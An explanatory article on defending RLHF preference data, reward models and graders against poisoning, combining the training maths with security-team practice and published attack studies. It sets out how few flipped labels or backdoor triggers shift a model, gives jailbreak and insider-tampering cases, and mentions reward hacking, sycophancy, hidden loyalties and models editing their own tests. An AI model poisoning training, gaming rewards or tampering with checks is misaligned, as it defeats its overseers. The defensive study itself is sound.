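# Protecting AI reward and training signals from deliberate manipulation, with the help of cybersecurity teams

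## How reward signals train AI systems, and what security teams do

An AI language model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Later training stages turn it into an assistant that answers questions or writes code, and they depend on signals about which behaviour is good. A training signal is any information that changes a model's behaviour during training, such as a person's choice between two answers, a user's rating, a score from a grading program, or a test result. Many of these signals become a reward, a numerical score for how good an output or action was. Training then makes outputs with high rewards more likely.

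Anyone who can alter the signals can therefore alter the model without directly editing its weights (the stored numbers that determine what it does). Protecting the signals takes both machine-learning engineers, who know how labels shape a model's behaviour, and security staff, who know how to collect logs, find intruders and limit the damage they do.

### From one label to a changed model

The best-known way to train on human judgement is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides it into three steps. Engineers first teach a language model to follow instructions, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally train the language model to earn high scores from the reward model.

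A preference label enters at the middle step. An annotator, often a contractor who works through a data vendor, sees a prompt and two answers, a and b, which usually come from a recent version of the model in training. The annotator picks one, following written instructions. Many interfaces also ask how strong the preference is, on a scale of five or eight points, but developers commonly reduce the reply to a single bit that records whether a beat b. This bit is the preference label. It is a relative judgement, and as Lambert points out, the winning answer need not be correct. It may only be less wrong than the other.

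The reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, r, for a prompt and an answer. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, links these numbers to choices:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r_a − r_b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ, the sigmoid, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. To fit the scores, the training program minimises this quantity, averaged over all labels:

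loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Under this loss, a label that contradicts the current scores moves them more than a label that agrees with them. If a leads by 1, a vote for b produces a gradient on the scores about 2.7 times as large as a vote for a does. This helps correct mistakes, but it also gives a false label more influence when it contradicts the current scores.

In the last step the language model, which the reinforcement-learning literature calls the policy, writes answers to a fresh set of prompts. The reward model scores each whole answer, and the training program adjusts the policy's weights in pursuit of this objective:

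maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_start)

Here x is a prompt, y an answer, π the policy and π_start the model before this step. The first term is the expected reward. KL, short for Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have drifted from the starting model's, and β sets how strongly that drift is penalized. Without a penalty like this, a policy can exploit the reward model's errors by producing repeated text or nonsense. The annotator's click affects this step only through the slight change it made to r, but that change can affect answers to prompts no annotator ever saw.

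The datasets are small by AI standards. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training method many developers copied, used 33,000 prompts for its reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Lambert says about 100,000 prompts is typical for each.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, uses the same labels and skips the reward model. It rests on a piece of algebra. For any given reward, the policy that best meets the RLHF objective gives each answer a probability proportional to π_start(y) · e^(r/β). Read backwards, this means that every policy implies a reward of its own, β · log(π(y)/π_start(y)), plus a term that is the same for all answers to a prompt and so cancels out of any comparison. Putting the implied reward into the Bradley-Terry loss gives the DPO loss:

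loss = −log σ( β · log[π(chosen)/π_start(chosen)] − β · log[π(rejected)/π_start(rejected)] )

Relative to the starting model, training must raise the probability of the chosen answer more, or lower it less, than that of the rejected answer. DPO is cheaper and simpler because the developer does not need a separate scorer and the policy does not have to write new answers during training. Lambert recommends that most practitioners start with methods of this kind. However, defenders have no standalone reward model to test on a suspicious topic before the labels reach the language model itself.

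### Ratings, model graders and tests

Training feedback can come from users as well as paid annotators. Many chat products put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer, and ChatGPT has shown some users two answers and asked which they prefer. Depending on the product, companies may use these clicks for training or only to compare model versions. They can also infer approval from behaviour, such as how long someone stays on a page or whether they repeat a question. These signals are plentiful, and anyone with an account can produce them.

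A language model can also do the annotator's job. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic uses for its Claude models, a model compares two answers against a written principle and picks the better one. Other developers give the model a rubric, a checklist for one prompt, and use the resulting score as the reward. Lambert cites research in which model judges gave inconsistent verdicts and favoured their own writing over other models'.

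When a task has a checkable result, a program can score the model's output, for example by comparing the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution or running the model's code against a set of tests. This method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, underlies the reasoning models that followed OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1. A grader is any program or model that scores outputs during training. An automatic test doesn't rely on opinions that could be corrupted, but it is still software, so it can contain mistakes and someone with access can edit it.

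### Disagreement, reward hacking and manipulation

A hypothetical developer trains a model on 100,000 preference labels, 500 from each of 200 annotators. Forty of the labels compare answers about a firm called X, and in 30 of them the annotator preferred the answer critical of X.

A reward model that fitted those forty labels exactly would score the critical answer about 1.1 higher, since σ(1.1) is 0.75. By the formula for the best policy, a lead of 1.1 multiplies the odds of a critical answer by 3 when β is 1, and by 9 when β is 0.5. In the second case, a model that began evenly split would criticise X 90% of the time, though only three quarters of the votes went that way. Real results would differ, because the reward model learns from all 100,000 labels together and the policy seldom reaches the exact optimum. Still, nobody would notice forty labels out of 100,000 by browsing, and they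 may be all the direct evidence the reward model has about X.

The count does not show why 30 votes went against the firm. Perhaps X has behaved badly and the annotators liked a frank answer. People also differ in taste, misread instructions and get tired, and the Bradley-Terry model allows for this by treating each label as a noisy report of an underlying preference. This noise partly averages out as labels accumulate, but biases that annotators share do not. Lambert lists several that annotators pass on to models in good faith, including preferences for long answers, flattery and certain kinds of formatting.

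The model's own behaviour can produce the same 30 votes without any attack. Reward hacking means earning high reward in a way the designers did not intend, as when a coding model passes its tests by writing in the expected outputs instead of solving the problem. A chat model might learn to use a confident tone whenever it criticises a company, because that tone scores well. Developers collect labels on answers from recent versions of the model, so the habit would then show up in the next batch of data as an apparent preference for criticism.

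AI models have already been optimised too hard against imperfect scores. In an Anthropic experiment that Lambert reproduces, researchers split a preference dataset in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against one of the reward models, and after about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that model stopped carrying over to the other. In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model so sycophantic that it endorsed a user's claim to be a god and a prophet. Lambert's explanation is that preference data can give too much weight to sounding supportive relative to being accurate, which can happen without deliberate manipulation.

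Someone may also have skewed the votes on purpose. Poisoning is the deliberate corruption of training data or rewards to make the resulting model behave as the attacker wishes. For example, a competitor of X might pay a few annotators to vote dishonestly. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, argue that this is unusually hard to detect because preferences are subjective and there is no gold standard to check them against. Even a person who reads every label cannot reliably pick out the false ones, since each might be a sincere but unusual opinion.

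That argument is convincing for a single label about a matter of taste. It is weaker when the prompt has a verifiable answer, and it does not cover which account submitted the label, when, from what device, or what else that account did. Thirty votes from three accounts in one evening need an explanation, even if each vote is defensible on its own, while thirty votes from 28 people over six weeks look like opinion.

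Honest disagreement, reward hacking and deliberate manipulation need different remedies, so telling them apart matters. More labels and clearer instructions help with honest disagreement, and a better reward model or grader helps with reward hacking. Neither removes a deliberate manipulator, who can adapt to the new instructions. But a developer who treats every unpopular opinion as an attack will throw out sincere annotators and train a blander model.

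### Integrity, the property at stake

Information security traditionally protects three properties. Confidentiality means that secrets stay secret, integrity means that data and systems remain authentic and uncorrupted, and availability means that systems work when people need them. A thief who copies the invented developer's 100,000 labels breaches confidentiality, and a week-long outage of the labelling website is a loss of availability. Someone who buys votes against X damages integrity, even though every file may still be in place and every server running.

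Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a policy report on backdoors and hidden loyalties in AI systems, contend that integrity gets too little attention compared with availability and confidentiality. Outages cost companies money at once, so they already have a reason to protect availability, and the research organisation RAND has published a detailed framework for defending model weights against theft. They found no equivalent for integrity. Banerjee and Aarne are arguing for government programmes, so they have a reason to stress the gap, but their technical point holds regardless. Security tools can flag an unauthorised change to a program's code, whereas poisoned data becomes part of what the model has learned and, in their words, leaves "no obvious fingerprints in the final system".

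Familiar integrity checks also can't establish whether an annotator labeled honestly. A cryptographic checksum, a short code that changes whenever a file changes, can only show that nobody has edited a label since the developer stored it.

### The daily work of a security team

Many organisations have a permanent team that monitors their computer systems, often called a security operations centre. MITRE's *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a guide from an American not-for-profit company, describes detecting, analysing and responding to incidents as the core of the job. These teams work from logs, the records that computers write automatically when someone signs in, changes a file or starts a program. Choosing which logs to collect takes skill, because collecting too few can leave no record of an intrusion, while collecting too many produces more data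 than analysts and their tools can handle.

The American standards agency NIST supplies much of the field's vocabulary. Its guide to handling incidents, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), defines an event as any observable occurrence on a computer system, and an adverse event as any event with a negative consequence. It reserves the narrower term "incident" for an occurrence that endangers the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information without lawful authority, or that breaks the law or the organisation's security or acceptable-use policies, or that is about to do either.

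Dishonest labelling doesn't fit this definition neatly, because an annotator who sells votes holds a valid account and does only what the account permits. But the definition also mentions policies, so if the annotators' terms of work forbid labelling for outside payment, a breach gives the security team grounds to open a case.

Day to day, software collects logs from many machines in one place, compares them with known signs of attack and normal patterns of use, and raises an alert when something stands out. Humans never see most of this data. Staff tune the software continually because an unusual event may be harmless, and a high false-positive rate (the share of harmless items that a detector wrongly flags) makes the important alerts hard to find. For teams that already handle incidents well, MITRE also recommends threat hunting, in which analysts search for intruders that the routine alerts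 have missed.

When an alert comes in, an analyst triages it by checking whether an incident has occurred, then estimating how serious and urgent it is. To decide which incidents to handle first, Nelson and colleagues suggest weighing factors such as the importance of the affected system, the harm to data and the prospects of recovery. They advise against handling incidents in order of arrival.

Containment comes next and means stopping the incident from spreading, for example by isolating a machine from the network. Teams sometimes delay this step to watch the attacker, who reveals nothing more once shut out. Nelson and colleagues consider such a delay dangerous and want the legal department to discuss it first. After containment, the team removes whatever the attacker left behind and closes the way in. During recovery, it restores the affected systems and operations, timing the work to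 account for the disruption the repair itself will cause. Throughout, investigators record what they find and protect those records from alteration, in case someone is dismissed or the matter goes to court.

Security staff share this work with others in the organization. Senior managers may have to approve shutting down an important service, and human resources becomes involved when an employee is suspected. The people responsible for the affected system or data, whom Nelson and colleagues call asset owners, often know best what to restore first. The machine-learning team is the asset owner for preference labels.

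MITRE's first strategy is to know what the organisation is protecting and why. In the hypothetical developer's logs, thirty votes against X appear as thirty ordinary form submissions from valid accounts. An analyst who doesn't know that these submissions influence the model's training has no reason to investigate them.

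## Deciding what to protect and from whom

A threat model is a written account of what an organisation wants to protect, who might attack it and how, and which attacks deserve attention first. For training signals, machine-learning and security staff have to write it together, because an engineer knows what deleting one sentence from a grader's prompt would do to the rewards, and a security analyst can find out which accounts are able to delete it.

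The engineer and the analyst can begin by following a single label through the system. The engineer describes each place where someone creates, copies, transforms or reads it, from the annotator's screen to the finished model. For each place, the analyst looks up which accounts can write there, including those used by automated jobs, and whether a log records their changes. The analyst should get the permissions from the systems themselves, because documentation tends to describe the access people were meant to have. They then do the same for a test result and a user's rating, which take other routes through the system.

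The findings belong in the security team's ordinary list of assets, which can easily omit training data. *Development-time threats*, part of an AI security guide from the non-profit OWASP, notes that ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security, does not explicitly cover the environment where developers build models. OWASP also warns that this environment needs unusual care because models have to learn from real data, whereas ordinary software can be tested with fake data.

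### The inventory

In the table, the preference store is the database or set of files where the developer keeps its labels, and a checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights.

| Asset | Who can change it | What a change could do |
|---|---|---|
| Collected text, such as web pages and public code | Anyone who publishes online; staff who run the collection and filtering software | Teach false claims or a trigger phrase, if the text survives filtering and later training |
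| Bought datasets | The supplier and its subcontractors; whoever controls the web addresses a dataset points to | The same, with less filtering if the buyer trusts the supplier |
| Annotation platform | Annotators; the vendor's administrators; staff who write the instructions | Add dishonest votes; shift all later votes through new instructions; steer a topic to chosen annotators |
| Preference store | Data engineers and automated jobs | Flip, delete or duplicate labels after honest annotators have submitted them |
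| Reward model | The engineers and jobs that train it; administrators of the storage that holds its weights | Alter the reward for every answer on a topic |
| Grader prompts and code | Engineers who can approve code; the provider of any outside model that acts as judge | Reward wrong or unsafe work on every task the grader scores |
| Training environments | Their builders and outside suppliers; the model in training, if its permissions allow | Leak answers, disable a test or add tasks that contain a trigger |
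| User feedback | Anyone with an account, including automated accounts | Push the model towards the answers a coordinated group prefers |
| Checkpoints | Training jobs; infrastructure administrators; staff who release models | Replace the model with a tampered one, bypassing every check on the data |

Some bought datasets contain only the web addresses of their material. LAION-400M, a large image collection, works this way. OWASP warns that the content at an address can change after the dataset's compilers have looked at it. A stored checksum for each item would reveal the change.

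Some kinds of access give an attacker far more influence than others. The hypothetical developer's data includes forty comparisons about firm X, spread at random over 200 annotators, or one for every five people. Suppose honest opinion about X splits evenly. To push the vote against X to 75%, as in the example, a rival would have to bribe half the annotators, or 100 people. If annotators may choose their own tasks, one bribed person could produce the same result by taking 20 of the forty comparisons, well within a quota of 500. An engineer with write access to the preference store would need to flip about ten records.

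The rule that assigns tasks to annotators therefore belongs in the inventory too, even though nobody would call it a training signal.

### Who might attack, and with what access

People who publish poisoned text need no access to the developer, but they have little control over the result. They cannot know whether the developer will collect the text, whether a filter will remove it, or whether later training will weaken its effect. Users who rate answers can influence training more directly if the developer trains on their ratings.

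Annotators are harder to classify as insiders or outsiders. Banerjee and Aarne write that attackers can poison most of the data for later training stages only with insider access, because it comes from private sources. An annotator at an outside vendor has that access without being on the developer's staff list. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), a paper on lessons from personnel security for people worried about AI, defines an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. The legitimate access matters, whoever pays the salary. Martin and Mercer also remark, without measuring it, that the people who fine-tune models for technology companies tend to be poorly paid gig workers whose ethical values are largely unknown. Low pay does make them cheaper to bribe.

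Martin and Mercer sort insiders by five characteristics: whether they act deliberately, how far an outsider directs them, how well they conceal what they do, when they became a threat, and how much access they have. Most known insiders became a threat after joining, rather than arriving with hostile plans. Insiders typically gain more access than their role gave them. A background check at hiring can't catch a grievance that forms later, and a list of permissions goes out of date, so the check needs repeating and the list needs updating.

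An intruder with a stolen password has the account owner's permissions. The intruder's edits look the same as an insider's in the preference store's records, so telling them apart requires other evidence, such as an unfamiliar device.

States can combine these routes. Banerjee and Aarne list network intrusion, recruitment of employees and compromise of suppliers among states' options. Recruitment seems a realistic worry because a former Google engineer was convicted of economic espionage and theft of AI trade secrets, crimes that the US Justice Department described as benefiting China. However, the case involved no tampering with a model.

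The teams should also list the model in training as a writer wherever it has write permission. Martin and Mercer argue that their definition of an insider still works with "entity" in place of "person". Banerjee and Aarne worry that a model with goals of its own might tamper with its successor's training. They judged that the models of the time probably lacked the ability, but noted that AI companies already used models to write code and wanted them to automate research. The teams can list a model without settling what it intends, because a model that earns reward for passing tests may learn to edit the tests if the environment lets it.

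### What an attacker might want

Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks into sabotage, which makes a model less capable, and subversion, which makes the model work for the attacker. They expect developers to notice sabotage fairly easily, because scores on standard tests fall. In a separate essay, Banerjee cautions that an attack might harm a model's real work without lowering its test scores, and that even a visible drop may be hard to trace to its cause.

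The mildest form of subversion is systematic bias, for instance in favour of a government's position. Banerjee and Aarne are least concerned about this form because evaluators can find it by asking many questions about political subjects. That works when the bias affects a whole subject, but a bias against one company appears only when somebody asks about that company, and evaluators cannot ask about every company in the world.

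A backdoor stays dormant until its trigger appears. The attacker has to choose between reach and concealment, and Banerjee gives two examples. A backdoor that inserts faulty code into any American software project would do great damage, but testers would probably set it off before release. One that waits for an obscure string such as "var_47" is easier to hide but affects only projects that contain the string. An attacker who can plant the string in a chosen project avoids much of this tradeoff.

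The most ambitious form is a hidden loyalty, in which the model would persistently scheme for a particular principal (the person or organisation whose interests it serves) across many situations and without any trigger. Banerjee and Aarne considered this the most serious long-term threat but thought that existing models were not yet capable of it. Researchers have since deliberately built simpler versions, and *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes the first test models with a narrow loyalty of this kind.

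### How Banerjee and Aarne rank the threats

Banerjee and Aarne rank poisoned data highest, both in pre-training, when a model learns from huge bodies of text, and in post-training, when it learns from examples and preferences. Outsiders can poison pre-training data, but the results are unpredictable. Poisoning post-training data usually requires inside access, but they think it may succeed more often because an insider can study the filters and write data that passes them. They also suspect that companies check post-training data less carefully because they have focused on threats from the public internet. This is an informed guess, since they cite no survey or audit.

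Direct damage to the weights ranks lower because it leaves traces. Weights set to zero are easy to see, and random changes raise the model's error well above the figures saved with earlier checkpoints. But Banerjee's essay cautions that a company in a hurry may never look at these records. Both works treat replacing an entire model as more serious, since the substitute may perform normally and no check on the training data would catch it. They recommend signed records and checksums for every checkpoint.

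Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers. They rate insiders and terrorist groups moderately likely to try, though they expect terrorist groups to use crude methods and have less chance of success. Among insiders, they want executives scrutinized especially closely, because executives can often override security controls and present unusual access as a business need. An inventory should therefore record who can waive a rule as well as who can write to a file.

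Banerjee and Aarne leave out criminals who want money, arguing that ransomware and theft pay better for less effort. That is reasonable for criminal gangs, which can choose their crimes. But a commercial rival of firm X might gain market share from a popular chatbot that disparages X, and it would gain none from ransomware. Banerjee and Aarne were writing about the most advanced models and American national security, so a smaller developer should examine their order of priorities before adopting it.

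Their treatment of user ratings needs the same adjustment. In a footnote, they describe how users could coax a model into undesirable answers and give each one a thumbs-up, gradually shifting its behaviour without breaking into anything. This deserves more than a footnote, because if a company trains on these ratings, attackers don't need inside access, which is otherwise the main obstacle to a post-training attack.

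### Shared vocabularies

The two teams can avoid some arguments about terms by using a public catalogue of attacks. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) classifies attacks by the kind of machine learning, the stage of a system's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Buying votes against X would be an attack at the training stage by someone who controls a few labels, wants a biased model and may know nothing about its design. Filling in these headings also shows when a threat has been described too vaguely, as with "an insider poisons the model", which leaves most of them blank.

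MITRE's ATLAS catalogues the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems. It is modelled on ATT&CK, which many security teams already use for ordinary intrusions, and it lists training data poisoning as a technique. Its format suits analysts who think of attacks as sequences of steps, such as stealing a password, reaching a data store and then altering the data. Paying an annotator for a particular label fits this format less well, because the annotator's normal access may be all the attacker needs.

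OWASP's guide is the most directly useful source for an inventory because it lists RLHF datasets, reward functions and AI agent configurations as things to protect. It recommends that developers keep versions of them, restrict access, compare what is running with the approved version, and have different people write, review and release each change. Like checksums, these measures address unauthorised edits but not dishonest votes from authorised accounts.

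### The DeepSeek and ByteDance cases

Banerjee and Aarne state as fact that Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous researcher, backdoored the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 by placing malicious text in public code repositories. Their source is a blog post by Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025), *Poison in the Pipeline*. Pliny had published jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, for more than 25 models in a public repository. When a prompt told R1 to research Pliny's writing on "liberating" AI models and then liberate itself, R1 dropped its restrictions even though it had no live internet connection. Figueroa and Pliny concluded that R1 had learned to do so from the repository during training.

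That may be right, but they inferred it from the model's behaviour and did not inspect any training data. They also don't report a comparison, such as the same request with an invented name in place of Pliny's. If R1 had also complied with that request, there would be little reason to blame the repository. Pliny claimed a similar success with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max. In that case, The Stack reported, the model's search tool fetched the planted text from the web while the model was answering. No training was involved, although a user would have seen much the same result.

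It is also unclear whether anyone meant to poison R1. Banerjee's essay, written before the report with Aarne, uses the different example of xAI's Grok 4, which dropped its safeguards when a user typed "!Pliny". Banerjee attributes this to training on posts from the social network X that were full of Pliny's jailbreaks, calls it unintentional, and knows of no evidence that Pliny secretly poisoned public repositories. The two models give some reason to think that public text can plant a trigger by accident, but they do not establish that there was a deliberate attack.

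The ByteDance case involved a person with legitimate access. In October 2024 ByteDance, which owns TikTok, responded to social-media posts that put the damage at up to $10 million by confirming that it had dismissed an intern in August for maliciously interfering with model training. It called reports of losses in the tens of millions and of 8,000 affected processors "seriously exaggerated", and said its commercial projects and large models were unaffected, as Rogelberg (2024) reported in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'*.

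Wang and Jin report in *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m* that an internal memo of 5 November alleged the intern had altered code in June and July, out of dissatisfaction with how resources were allocated, and had disrupted a research project. ByteDance sued for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology, and a Beijing court accepted the case.

Xu (2024), in *Ex-Intern Sued by ByteDance for USD1.1 Million Wins Global AI Paper Award*, quotes a company insider as saying that the intern repeatedly denied the accusation, blamed another intern for interfering with the code and complained to the police of defamation. If the insider's account is accurate, both sides agree that somebody interfered and dispute only who it was. The web page *Ethical Challenges Related to the NeurIPS 2024 Best Paper Award* goes further than the company, alleging five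 months of attacks on at least two projects, including altered checkpoints. The page was written to persuade the research community to reconsider the award, so it is not a neutral source.

No court had ruled when these accounts appeared. The evidence that someone tampered with the training code is still fairly good, since ByteDance had little to gain by inventing an embarrassing lapse in its own security, but the evidence about who did it is contested. As alleged, the episode fits the pattern Martin and Mercer describe as usual, in which a trusted person turns against the organization after joining, here over an ordinary workplace grievance. Banerjee and Aarne call attacks on training infrastructure plausible but leave them out of their analysis, so it does not cover this episode.

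Neither case involved a false preference label or an altered reward.

### How much to read into a short record

A sceptic can point to threats that have caused much alarm but little harm. The most cited example of planted text is the Pravda network, about 150 Russian websites that have published millions of articles suited to the programs that collect text for AI. Banerjee, who takes the general threat seriously, found no good evidence that the articles had entered training data and changed a model's behaviour. A preliminary study found disinformation in only 5% of chatbot responses. The chatbots referred to the network's sites almost only when answering narrow questions with little reliable coverage, and they could have found those pages by web search rather than in training data.

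Banerjee replies that the record may suffer from survivorship bias, because the most successful sabotage goes undiscovered, victims dislike publicity, and attackers have no reason to advertise. Martin and Mercer make a similar point about AI systems as insiders, finding it unsurprising that few cases have surfaced when no one is actively searching.

The reply is sound as a warning against complacency, but it doesn't show that hidden attacks exist, because someone could make the same reply even if no attack had ever happened. The number of public cases equals the number of attacks, times the share that victims discover, times the share of discovered attacks that they disclose. If victims discovered one attack in ten and disclosed one in five of those, fifty attacks would produce one public case. Nobody knows either share, but a developer can at least measure the first for its own systems by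 planting known-bad samples and checking how many its filters catch, a test that Banerjee and Aarne recommend.

### Three threats for the hypothetical developer

A foreign intelligence service is unlikely to target the developer with 100,000 labels. Someone with a stake in one topic, such as a rival of firm X, is a more likely attacker, so the ranking should reflect what that person can reach.

Paid votes on a narrow topic top the list of threats if annotators can choose their tasks. The rival needs only one or two willing people with no technical skill, each vote can be defended as an opinion, and a model that disparages X could pass every general test. The vendor's staff are obvious people for the rival to approach because they know which annotators handle which subjects. If the developer assigns tasks at random, the rival needs 100 accomplices and this threat moves down the list.

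The next threat is a direct edit to the preference store, the reward model or a grader, by an employee or by an intruder with an employee's password. It requires more access and leaves more traces in logs, but altering ten records could have as much effect as those 100 accomplices, and a change to a grader could affect every task it scores. The ByteDance allegations are the closest public precedent. Once random assignment is in place, direct edits are the developer's most serious threat.

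Coordinated user ratings rank third, but only if the developer trains on them. Attackers can open accounts cheaply and without an accomplice, but the developer decides how much weight to give the ratings and can stop using them, which it can't easily do with its labels. Planted web text and hidden loyalties rank lower for this kind of company. If it began selling a model that writes software for governments, an insider recruited by a state would rank first.

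## How few corrupted labels it takes to change a model

An employee who could edit the preference store would need to change only a small part of it to alter the model. A short calculation with the hypothetical developer's forty comparisons about firm X shows why.

### Twenty labels about firm X

The critical answer won 30 of the forty comparisons. Let d be the reward model's score for a critical answer minus its score for a favourable one. If nothing else influences d, the Bradley-Terry loss over the forty labels is

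loss(d) = −30 · log σ(d) − 10 · log σ(−d)

The slope of this curve is 40 · σ(d) − 30. Training settles where the slope is zero, at d = ln(30/10) = 1.10, the same lead as before.

If someone who wants to protect X's reputation flips 20 of the 30 critical votes, the count becomes 10 to 30, and d becomes ln(10/30) = −1.10. With β at 0.5, the evenly split model from the earlier example would then criticise X 10% of the time instead of 90%. The 20 flipped labels are 0.02% of the 100,000 in the data.

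Flipping a label is efficient because it takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other. Someone who could only add labels would need 80 new favourable votes to reverse the original 30 to 10 ratio, bringing the count to 90 to 30.

The size of the whole dataset doesn't affect this. If the developer had ten million labels but still only forty about X, the same 20 flips would have the same effect, though they would make up only 0.0002% of the labels. A percentage is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many honest labels are about the same subject.

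Treating d as a free number is a simplification, because a real reward model computes its scores from features that many topics share, such as whether an answer is frank or cites evidence. After training on thousands of honest labels about other companies, the model may favour frank answers in general, which would weaken the effect of the 20 flips. The effect could also spread, so that the model marks down criticism of companies that resemble X. Developers also usually stop training before the model fits every label exactly. The calculation shows that a small edit can be enough, but not what a particular model will do.

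There is some evidence that corrupted labels can damage one of a reward model's abilities while largely sparing others. *SAFER* (2025) describes flipping labels in the training data of two small reward models, with 1 billion and 3 billion weights. When the researchers chose which labels to flip using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into more interpretable features, the models became much worse at judging safety, but their scores on ordinary chat stayed about the same. When the researchers chose labels by their reward scores instead, both abilities got worse. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) describes a similar attack, in which a hostile training platform flips labels on one topic so that the reward model misjudges answers about it.

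### Experiments with flipped and added labels

Researchers have tried corrupting preference data for several purposes. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RLHFPoison*, introduced a method called RankPoison to make a model's answers longer, which costs customers more when a company charges by the token (a word or piece of a word). Wu and colleagues, cited earlier on the difficulty of detection, tried to promote or demote one chosen answer. Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, tried to make a model praise or disparage names such as Coca-Cola, Pfizer and Shell. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, planted a backdoor that made a model trained with DPO give harmful answers.

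In the table, 7B means seven billion weights.

| Study | Model | Data changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | LLaMA-7B | 5% of labels flipped | Average answer grew from 63 to 86 tokens |
| Wu and colleagues | Reward model built on LLaMA-7B | 0.3% of labels flipped | 100% success in promoting or demoting the chosen answer |
| Wu and colleagues | Language model after full RLHF | 1% of labels flipped | Model gave the chosen answer 93% of the time, up from under 1% |
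| Baumgärtner and colleagues | FLAN-T5, 3B reward model and 11B language model | Added pairs equal to 1–5% of the dataset | 18 of 24 attempts succeeded |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, trained with DPO | 0.5% of pairs flipped, with a trigger added to their prompts | Harm rating of 3.4 out of 5 when the trigger was present |

These percentages are not directly comparable. RankPoison's 5% was roughly 16,500 flips in a dataset of about 330,000 comparisons. That is a lot of flips for an extra 23 tokens per answer, but the attack had to change the model's answers on every subject. The choice of labels also mattered, because answers grew only to 74 tokens when Wang and colleagues flipped the same number at random among pairs where the shorter answer had won. The random flips also raised the share of harmful answers from 7% to 14%, which a developer might notice, while the chosen flips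 raised it to 10%.

The 0.3% in the experiment by Wu and colleagues is only about 90 labels out of 30,000, but it is the extreme end of their results and shouldn't be treated as typical. The test was hard because the attack had to promote the answer that an uncorrupted reward model scored lowest. However, they ran it only once because it took so much computing, and they attribute the result partly to the dataset, which repeats many of the same prompts and answers, so an attacker can find many comparisons that bear on the target. In two of their three simulated robot-control tasks, the best attack succeeded little more than half the time even with 10% of labels flipped.

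Baumgärtner and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if the intended mentions kept rising and appeared in at least 10% of answers after three rounds of training. Praise was easy to plant, and in 10 of 12 attempts at least 95% of the final model's answers mentioned the name favourably. Criticism was harder, and in five of 12 attempts no more than 3% of answers contained it. This is mildly reassuring for firm X, and a model that praised Coca-Cola in nearly every answer would also make the attack easy to notice.

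Their attack corrupted two stages at once, because the added answers also went into the examples that first taught the language model to respond. When they used a clean reward model to choose among the corrupted language model's answers, it rarely chose one with the planted content until most of the answers had it. They also estimated that corrupting the reward model alone would probably work only if the clean language model already mentioned the name in more than about 5% of its answers. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the model sometimes produces. If the attack needs the name to appear in answers about cooking or travel, the clean model may not mention it often enough, but it will nearly always mention X when answering a question about X.

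The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) reports that PoisonBench, a benchmark by Fu and colleagues, showed that very little corrupted preference data can make models less helpful, harmless and truthful. Fu and colleagues tested 21 models and found that larger ones were not reliably more resistant.

### The claim that DPO is easier to poison

Pathmanathan and colleagues report that corrupting 0.5% of the data was enough to backdoor DPO, whereas methods based on proximal policy optimization (PPO) needed at least 4%. PPO is the reinforcement-learning algorithm that many developers use for the last step of RLHF. The 4% figure comes from earlier work by Rando and Tramèr, so the difference does not necessarily mean that DPO is eight times more fragile.

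The 0.5%, about 212 pairs, sufficed only when Pathmanathan and colleagues chose the pairs using a model they had already trained on the clean data. When they chose pairs at random, attacking DPO took 4–5%, about the same as attacking PPO. Rando and Tramèr had tried a comparable selection method against PPO and gained nothing from it, so PPO may resist a selective attacker better than DPO does. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that PPO's separate reward model gives some protection, but they did not test this.

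Even the 0.5% result varied. On Llama 2 7B, after five passes through the data, the selected pairs raised the harm rating to 3.42, compared with 2.26 for the same number of random pairs and 3.43 for eight times as many. On Mistral 7B, another open model, poisoning 0.5% of the pairs had less than half the effect of poisoning 1% on the researchers' other measure, which used a clean reward model's scores. A lower β made poisoning more effective, as the formula for the best policy suggests.

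Whether an attack uses a trigger matters more to a defender than whether the model is trained with DPO or PPO. An attacker must add text to the prompts to plant a trigger, and an annotator who only picks between two answers can't do that. Without a trigger, Pathmanathan and colleagues had to flip about 25% of the labels to make the model harmful in general, even when they chose those labels carefully.

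That 25% is far higher than the 0.02% in the calculation about X, largely because more honest labels counteract the attack. Nearly every honest label in a safety dataset trains a model to avoid harm, so an attacker who wants general harmfulness has to outweigh much of the dataset. Only forty labels directly concern X, and hardly any directly counteract an attack that uses a trigger phrase honest prompts never contain.

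### Making the same attack cheaper

An attacker may not need all the flips in a published attack. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, start from the fact that different sets of labels can produce the same reward model. They write the reward as

r(x, y) = w · φ(x, y)

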